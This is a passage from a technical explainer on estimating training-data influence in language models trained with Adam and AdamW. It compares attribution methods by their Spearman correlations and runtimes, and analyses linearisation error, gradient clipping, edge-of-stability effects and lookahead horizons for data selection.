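Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, selects these subsets with random masks that each keep some gradient entries and discard the rest. In the two-weight example, a mask that keeps only the first weight turns the two divided gradients into 1 and 0, and one that keeps only the second turns them into 0 and 20. Each mask omits part of the gradient, but twice the average of the two masks' inner products equals the full inner product.

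The library records each layer's input and error vectors during the ordinary backward pass. It computes selected entries of the gradient matrix by multiplying the matching input and error values for each token and summing the products, so it never forms the full matrix. It then applies Adam's rule to each selected entry, using the current moments m and v. For AdamW-influence, it also saves both moments before and after every update, which is enough to recover the batch gradient gₜ = (mₜ − β₁mₜ₋₁)/(1 − β₁).

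A mask can miss a few important weights entirely, whereas every entry contributes to a random projection. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues averaged scores over ten non-overlapping masks. They trained three language models on 512 short blocks of Wikipedia text, replayed training without each of 50 blocks in turn, and compared the effects on 64 queries with the estimated scores. The table gives the average Spearman correlation and the time to score all the queries on one B200 GPU, excluding training.

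| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 512 weights per layer in each mask | 0.680, 10 s | 0.526, 51 s | 0.437, 73 s |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer in each mask | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845, 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699, 15 s | 0.420, 50 s | 0.303, 126 s |
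| EK-FAC, all weights | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
| TrackStar, in Bergson | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |
| MAGIC, in Bergson | 0.833, 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Larger masks improved the correlation for every model but took two to three times as long. On GPT-2, using all the weights raised the correlation further, from 0.762 to 0.845, but took 40 times as long as the larger masks. That version keeps every weight by working backwards from the queries, so its running time grows with the number of queries.

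Masks do little to reduce the memory that training itself needs. With the larger masks, OLMo-3-7B needed 138 GB, mostly for the weights, gradients and moments, which take 16 bytes per parameter in 32-bit training.

The test favours methods that follow the training run, because it measures the effect of removing a block from a specific step. Interpreting v as curvature assumes that directions have settled, but few can have done so in only 16 updates. TrackStar's lower correlations are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a model trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

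## Where the linear approximation breaks down

An influence score can differ from the replayed result because it uses the wrong optimiser's formula, as the SGD proxy does, or because it uses the right formula but approximates a curved response with a straight line. Rounding also adds numerical noise to the replayed result. For example, an untrained classifier with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds away changes smaller than about 0.0000001 in a number of that size.

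### Separating the three errors

Deng and colleagues measured these errors on a multilayer perceptron with about 13,000 weights, which they trained with AdamW on MNIST. For each removed example, they took the absolute error of SGD-influence and split it into three parts:

- The optimiser mismatch is the amount by which the absolute error falls when AdamW-influence replaces SGD-influence.
- The update-estimation error comes from predicting the wrong shift in the final weights. It is the size of the inner product between the query gradient and the difference between the true and predicted shifts.
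- The remainder contains the curvature of the query loss and numerical noise.

Suppose that removing an example raises the query loss by 10 units. SGD-influence predicts a rise of 2, AdamW-influence predicts 7, and the query gradient multiplied by the true shift in the weights gives 9.5. The error of SGD-influence is 8, of which 5 is optimiser mismatch, 2.5 is update-estimation error and 0.5 is the remainder.

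At learning rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, error in estimating the update made up nearly all of the error left after correcting the optimiser. Expanding the query loss to first order therefore caused little error in this network, although it caused all of the error in the earlier three-step example.

Deng and colleagues attribute the update-estimation error to the first-order expansion of the training steps. But AdamW-influence also replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, and the decomposition counts any error from this replacement as update-estimation error too. It therefore doesn't show how much of that error an exact derivative would remove.

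Optimiser mismatch accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and for examples removed near the end of training, but SGD-influence doesn't necessarily rank examples worst in those cases. For example, if √v̂ were 0.01 for every weight and Adam had no momentum, SGD-influence would predict shifts a hundred times too small. Almost all of the error would come from optimiser mismatch, but SGD-influence would still rank the examples in the last batch perfectly.

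### Learning rate and run length

The learning rate strongly affected the rankings. The table gives average Spearman correlations with replayed training for the two MNIST networks, both trained with AdamW for 78 steps.

| Learning rate | Perceptron, AdamW-influence | Perceptron, SGD-influence | Convolutional network, AdamW-influence | Convolutional network, SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.948 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.523 |
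| 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| 10⁻² | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.027 |

The scores are most accurate at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but Adam can't move any weight by much more than 0.0001 in 78 steps at that rate, so the network hardly changes. At 10⁻³, Adam's default, the scores for both networks are poor even with the formula for Adam.

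For the convolutional network, lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ did not improve the correlation. Linearisation error should keep shrinking as the rate falls, so something else must limit the correlation. Possible causes are the random mask, which left some of this network's weights out of the calculation, and numerical noise, which matters more when the true effects are tiny.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the run, as experiments with GPT-2 show. Deng and colleagues continued the model's pretraining for three epochs on datasets of three different sizes.

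| Learning rate | 65,000 tokens, 48 steps | 131,000 tokens, 48 steps | 262,000 tokens, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.327 |

Going from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens doubled the length of each text block but not the number of steps, so only the last column shows the effect of more steps. Doubling the steps halved the correlation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but barely lowered it at 10⁻⁵. The effects of learning rate and run length therefore compound, as we would expect if each step adds an error and later steps carry it forward.

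Llama 3.2 was more sensitive. Its correlation fell from 0.665 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.342 at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.276 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. When the same researchers fine-tuned all of Llama's weights on selected data from Tulu 3, they used 4 × 10⁻⁵, 80 times the lowest of these rates.

### Estimating the error at each step

Let α be the fraction of an example's gradient that we remove, so α = 0 leaves the run unchanged and α = 1 removes the example. AdamW-influence calculates how fast the weights change with α at α = 0 and uses that rate all the way to α = 1. At each training step, the leading error is the next term of the Taylor expansion, which is half the second derivative with respect to α.

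For one weight, Adam's step is −ηu with u = m̂/h, where h = √v̂ + ε. Writing primes for derivatives with respect to α and applying the quotient rule twice gives

u″ = m̂″/h − 2m̂′h′/h² − m̂h″/h² + 2m̂h′²/h³

The first term would exist under any optimiser. To first order, a shift δθ in the weights changes a later batch gradient by δg = Hδθ. The loss's third derivatives, which measure how fast the curvature changes, add a second-order change that grows with the square of the shift and enters m̂″.

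The other three terms exist only because the denominator responds to the gradient. Each is proportional to (δg)²/v̂, multiplied by ratios such as m̂/√v̂ and g/√v̂. Deng and colleagues treat these ratios as no larger than about 1, which gives an estimate of the error at step t:

ηₜ (‖δθ‖²/√v̂ₜ + (δg)²/v̂ₜ)

where ‖δθ‖ is the length of the whole shift.

The third-derivative and denominator terms both grow as v̂ shrinks, but so does the linear response, which is about δg/√v̂. Relative to that response, the denominator term grows, while the third-derivative term stays the same for a given shift. The table shows this for a weight whose gradient changes by 0.001, with constant factors omitted.

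| √v̂ | Linear response | Denominator term | Denominator term relative to linear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

So the linear estimate is reliable only where the change in the gradient is much smaller than √v̂.

The scaling requires √v̂ to be much larger than ε and the batch gradient to be no larger than √v̂. Adam doesn't guarantee the second condition. Late in training, a gradient can be up to 4.5 times √v̂ at β₂ = 0.95 and 32 times at β₂ = 0.999. The estimate also doesn't account for the share of each running average's weight that falls on the changed gradients. After 50 steps of changed gradients late in a long run at β₂ = 0.999, those gradients have only about 5% of the weight in v.

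The formula omits the third derivatives, which in effect sets them to the same constant for every weight and batch. This makes the balance between the two terms arbitrary. If we multiply the loss by ten, Adam's training (apart from the effect of ε) and the true errors don't change. But √v̂ rises tenfold, so the first term of the estimate falls to a tenth of its value while the second stays the same.

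Estimating the error in the final weights requires carrying the error from each step through to the end of the run. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for this, but in their test they added up the errors as if later training neither shrank nor amplified them. They calculated this estimate for all 4,992 training examples in each of four runs, which covered the two MNIST networks at learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. Its Spearman correlation with the measured error in the final weights was between 0.83 and 0.89.

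This correlation is good enough to identify scores that are likely to be unreliable, but the estimate gives only the size of an error, so it can't correct the score. Part of the correlation may come from timing, because examples from early batches have larger errors, and counting the remaining steps would predict some of the differences. The estimate also needs each example's shift at every later step. The backward recurrence gives only the final shift, so the estimate appears to require a separate forward calculation for each example.

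### How long a quadratic model of the loss stays accurate

The third-derivative term would be zero if the loss were exactly quadratic. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how close a language model's loss is to quadratic. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens using Adam and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint, they continued training with the loss replaced by its quadratic expansion around that checkpoint, keeping the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule.

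The table shows how long the expansion predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole run. Each test covered 10% of the run, so 10 is the highest possible value. Batch sizes are given in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Starting point | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% of training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
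| 70% of training | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 90% of training | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |

In these runs, the learning rate decreased gradually towards the end. The expansions were much less accurate with a constant learning rate. The quadratic model also used a Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the full Hessian, so some of the early failures may come from the curvature that this matrix omits.

Unrolling requires less than this test does. It expands the loss again at every step, so the expansion only has to be accurate over the distance between the original run and the run without the example, not over the distance the model travels. SOURCE, however, treats the curvature as constant over long segments of training. The results suggest this is reasonable near the end of a run with a decaying learning rate but doubtful in the first half.

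### Removing a whole example or a group

The error estimate is zero at the removal step because the weights have not shifted yet. It therefore leaves out the error from removing an example's whole gradient at once, which can be large at the first step of training or during a gradient spike.

Liu and Li tested how the error depends on the size of the change by replacing one batch's gradient with another's, either fully or by a fraction α of the difference. The linear calculation leaves out the squared part of the change in v, which is proportional to α². In their quadratic models, the typical error in the predicted change in loss was 1.2% of that change at α = 1/32 and 10.1% at α = 1/4. If this trend continued to a full replacement, the error would be about 40%. The table gives the same measure for the real networks.

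| Network | α = 1/16 | α = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 4.6% | 11.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| Pythia language models | 3.9% | 9.5% |

Removing one example changes the batch gradient much less than replacing the whole batch does. If gradients are independent between examples and average close to zero, the change is about an eleventh as large for a batch of 64, and about a quarter as large for a batch of eight, as in the Llama runs. On this evidence, the effect of a typical single removal should stay fairly close to linear for the 8 to 12 steps that Liu and Li followed. The low correlations over whole runs are probably due more to errors that build up after those steps.

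In a smooth network, halving the change should halve the linear approximation's relative error, and it did for the perceptron. For the convolutional network, it reduced the relative error by only about 8% after 12 steps. This network used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. When a shift in the weights pushes a unit's input across zero, the gradient jumps in a way that a derivative can't predict.

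Linear scores can also misstate the effect of removing a group of examples, because a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Suppose three examples contribute equally to the earlier 30-fold gradient spike at β₂ = 0.999. In units of the learning rate, removing any one of them changes the weight by 0.49, so the three individual changes sum to 1.46 (using unrounded values), but removing all three together changes it by 2.18. Even exact individual scores would therefore underestimate the group's effect by a third, because each example raises Adam's denominator for the others.

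At the first step of training, Adam's update depends only on the sign of the gradient, if epsilon is negligible. Removing several examples together can therefore change the update even when removing any one of them has no effect. For example, if the batch gradient for a parameter is 0.5 and three examples contribute 0.2 each, removing one leaves the sign unchanged, but removing all three reverses it.

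Removing one example from a run of several epochs is also a group removal, because it deletes a gradient from each epoch. The GPT-2 runs lasted three epochs, but the replayed results come from deleting the example at only one step, so they don't show the effect of removing it from all three epochs.

Predictions for groups of examples can still be accurate. The earlier MAGIC experiment on Gemma reached a score of 0.97 when about 3,000 examples were removed at a time. But those examples were spread over the whole training set, and the added constant in Adam's denominator made the optimiser less sensitive to small values of v̂. The result may not extend to near-copies in the same batch or to standard Adam.

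### Gradient clipping

Deng and colleagues clipped Llama's gradients to a length of 1, but the AdamW-influence recurrence contains no term for this.

Suppose the batch gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and clipping scales it down to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). One example contributes (0.6, 0.8) to the gradient before clipping. Without that example, the gradient is (2.4, 3.2), which clipping also reduces to (0.6, 0.8). Removing the example therefore leaves the clipped gradient unchanged, but a formula that ignores clipping would subtract the example's full contribution.

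Clipping also links weights that Adam treats separately. Suppose one unusual example contributes (10, 0) to the gradient and the rest of the batch contributes (0, 0.5). Clipping to a norm of 1 reduces the total to about (1, 0.05). Without the unusual example, the gradient is (0, 0.5) and is not clipped, so the second weight's gradient is ten times larger. A formula that ignores clipping predicts no change for the second weight, because the example's own gradient there is zero.

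Adding the derivative of clipping would solve part of the problem. If the batch gradient g has a length above 1 and ĝ is the vector of length 1 in the same direction, a small change δg in the original gradient changes the clipped gradient by

(δg − ĝ(ĝ·δg)) / ‖g‖

This formula removes the part of the change that points along the batch gradient and scales down the rest. It correctly predicts no effect in the first example. In the second, it predicts only about a ninth of the rise in the second weight's gradient, because removing the training example ends the clipping.

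The effect of clipping on the Llama scores depends on how often gradients exceeded the limit and by how much. If clipping shrank every batch's gradient by the same factor, Adam's normalisation would cancel most of the effect on training. Computing the scores would still require scaling each example's gradient by that factor, because Adam's moments contain clipped gradients.

### Training near Adam's stability limit

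In most of the earlier examples, the shift from a removed example shrinks as training continues. This stops when the curvature is too high for the learning rate. Take one direction in which the loss is quadratic, freeze the preconditioner, and let s be the curvature after Adam's rescaling. The shift then follows

δₜ₊₁ = (1 + β₁ − (1 − β₁)ηs) δₜ − β₁ δₜ₋₁

The shift stops decaying when it keeps the same size and changes sign at every step. Substituting δₜ₊₁ = δₜ₋₁ = −δₜ gives the limit

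s = 2(1 + β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

For β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. Without momentum it would be 2/η, so momentum raises it 19-fold, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* also points out. AdamW's weight decay multiplies the limit by 1 − ηλ/2, which makes almost no difference at ordinary settings.

The change at the limit is abrupt. The table shows the factor by which the shift eventually grows or shrinks at each step when β₁ = 0.9.

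| ηs | Factor per step |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 37.9 | 0.95 |
| 38 | 1 |
| 38.5 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.5 |

A shift that grows by 20% per step is 38 times as large after 20 steps. Rounding errors grow in the same way, so the replayed result becomes less reliable too.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that Adam tends to train at this limit. In full-batch training of several image networks, the highest preconditioned curvature rose to about 38/η and stayed there. The corresponding limit held for other values of β₁ and for AdamW.

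When the preconditioned curvature passes the limit, the weights start to oscillate and the gradients grow. This raises v, which shortens Adam's steps and brings the preconditioned curvature back below the limit, so Adam doesn't diverge. The cycle then repeats.

AdamW-influence captures only part of this feedback. It includes the change in v that is proportional to δg but omits the (δg)² term, which dominates once δg is large compared with the gradient. The linear calculation can therefore predict a shift that keeps growing after the true difference between the two runs has stopped growing. This may be why the derivative overflowed in Lee and colleagues' 30,518-step run.

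Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, kept the formula for the limit but found that the highest preconditioned curvature can stay well above the limit, especially when β₁ is small. The curvature along the preconditioned gradient stays close to the limit, but directions with higher curvature can persist if the gradient has almost no component along them.

They also observed that successive gradients repeatedly point in nearly opposite directions, including in GPT-2 medium. At exactly the limit, the shift caused by removing an example reverses at every step, so the example's influence score could be positive if training ended at one step and negative if it ended at the next. Fong and Yang found that averaging the weights over recent steps suppresses the oscillations in the loss. Computing influence scores at the averaged weights might make them steadier too, but Fong and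 Yang didn't test attribution.

With small batches, the highest preconditioned curvature is usually below 38/η, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiments it was lower for smaller batches. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports values of 16% to 27% of 38/η late in training for an image network with batches of 1,000.

Such runs can still be close to instability, because noise between batches can destabilise training at a lower curvature. Meterez and colleagues tested this more directly on their language model. They froze the preconditioner and the quadratic expansion at several checkpoints, then continued training with different learning rates and batch sizes to see which runs diverged. Most of the original training was within a factor of two of the stability boundary. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, the boundary followed a roughly fixed ratio of learning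 rate to batch size, so larger batches allowed higher learning rates. With batches of 1,024, the boundary depended mainly on the learning rate.

One study had to exclude the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature, because otherwise nearly every run diverged after a single spike. It links these outliers to rare tokens and rarely active units. If a token is absent for long enough, Adam's second-moment estimate v for its embedding falls almost to zero. Dividing the token's next gradient by the √v̂ computed before that gradient then gives a huge step. Examples with rare tokens are therefore likely to get unreliable scores when the preconditioner is frozen at its previous value.

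Noise can also make a typical shift very different from the average. Meterez and colleagues give an example in which each batch multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0 or −2, with equal probability. The shift caused by removing an example would be multiplied in the same way. After ten steps, it is zero in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible batch sequences and 1,024 times its original size in the other. The average over all sequences therefore equals the original shift.

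### Choosing how far ahead to look

Data selection methods can limit these errors by predicting only a few steps ahead, as Deng and colleagues did in their Llama experiments. Let K be the number of steps after the current one, so K = 0 means the effect immediately after the current step. They tested K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 on the MNIST perceptron, training for 20 epochs and keeping the best 32 of 64 candidates at each step. The value of K that gave the lowest test error depended on the learning rate.

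| Learning rate | Best K | Share of the gradient applied by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5 | 47% |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 69% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 | 94% |

The last column, which assumes a constant preconditioner and β₁ = 0.9 late in training, shows why looking ahead can help under Adam. With K = 0, the score covers only the first 10% of the parameter movement the gradient causes and none of the response to later batches. A larger K includes more of both, but it adds linearisation error at every step and requires more assumptions about later batches, which are still unknown at selection time. At a lower learning rate, each step adds less error, so a longer horizon is worthwhile.

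The best K at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ may be higher than 25, since that was the longest horizon tested. Each tenfold cut in the learning rate made the best horizon only 2 to 2.5 times longer, so K has to be tuned for each training setup. For Llama, Deng and colleagues used K = 2.

Offline selection scores examples over a complete run and then trains again on the best ones. In full fine-tuning of Llama on Tulu 3, scoring over these short horizons during training gave a test perplexity of 1.886 when half of the data was kept, against 1.957 for offline selection. When 80% was kept, the figures were 1.933 and 1.939, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

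This agrees with the explanation that errors build up over long horizons, but another difference could also contribute. Offline scores describe a run on all the data, whereas the final model trains only on the selected part and so follows a different path. Scoring during training uses the weights and moments the final model has at each step.
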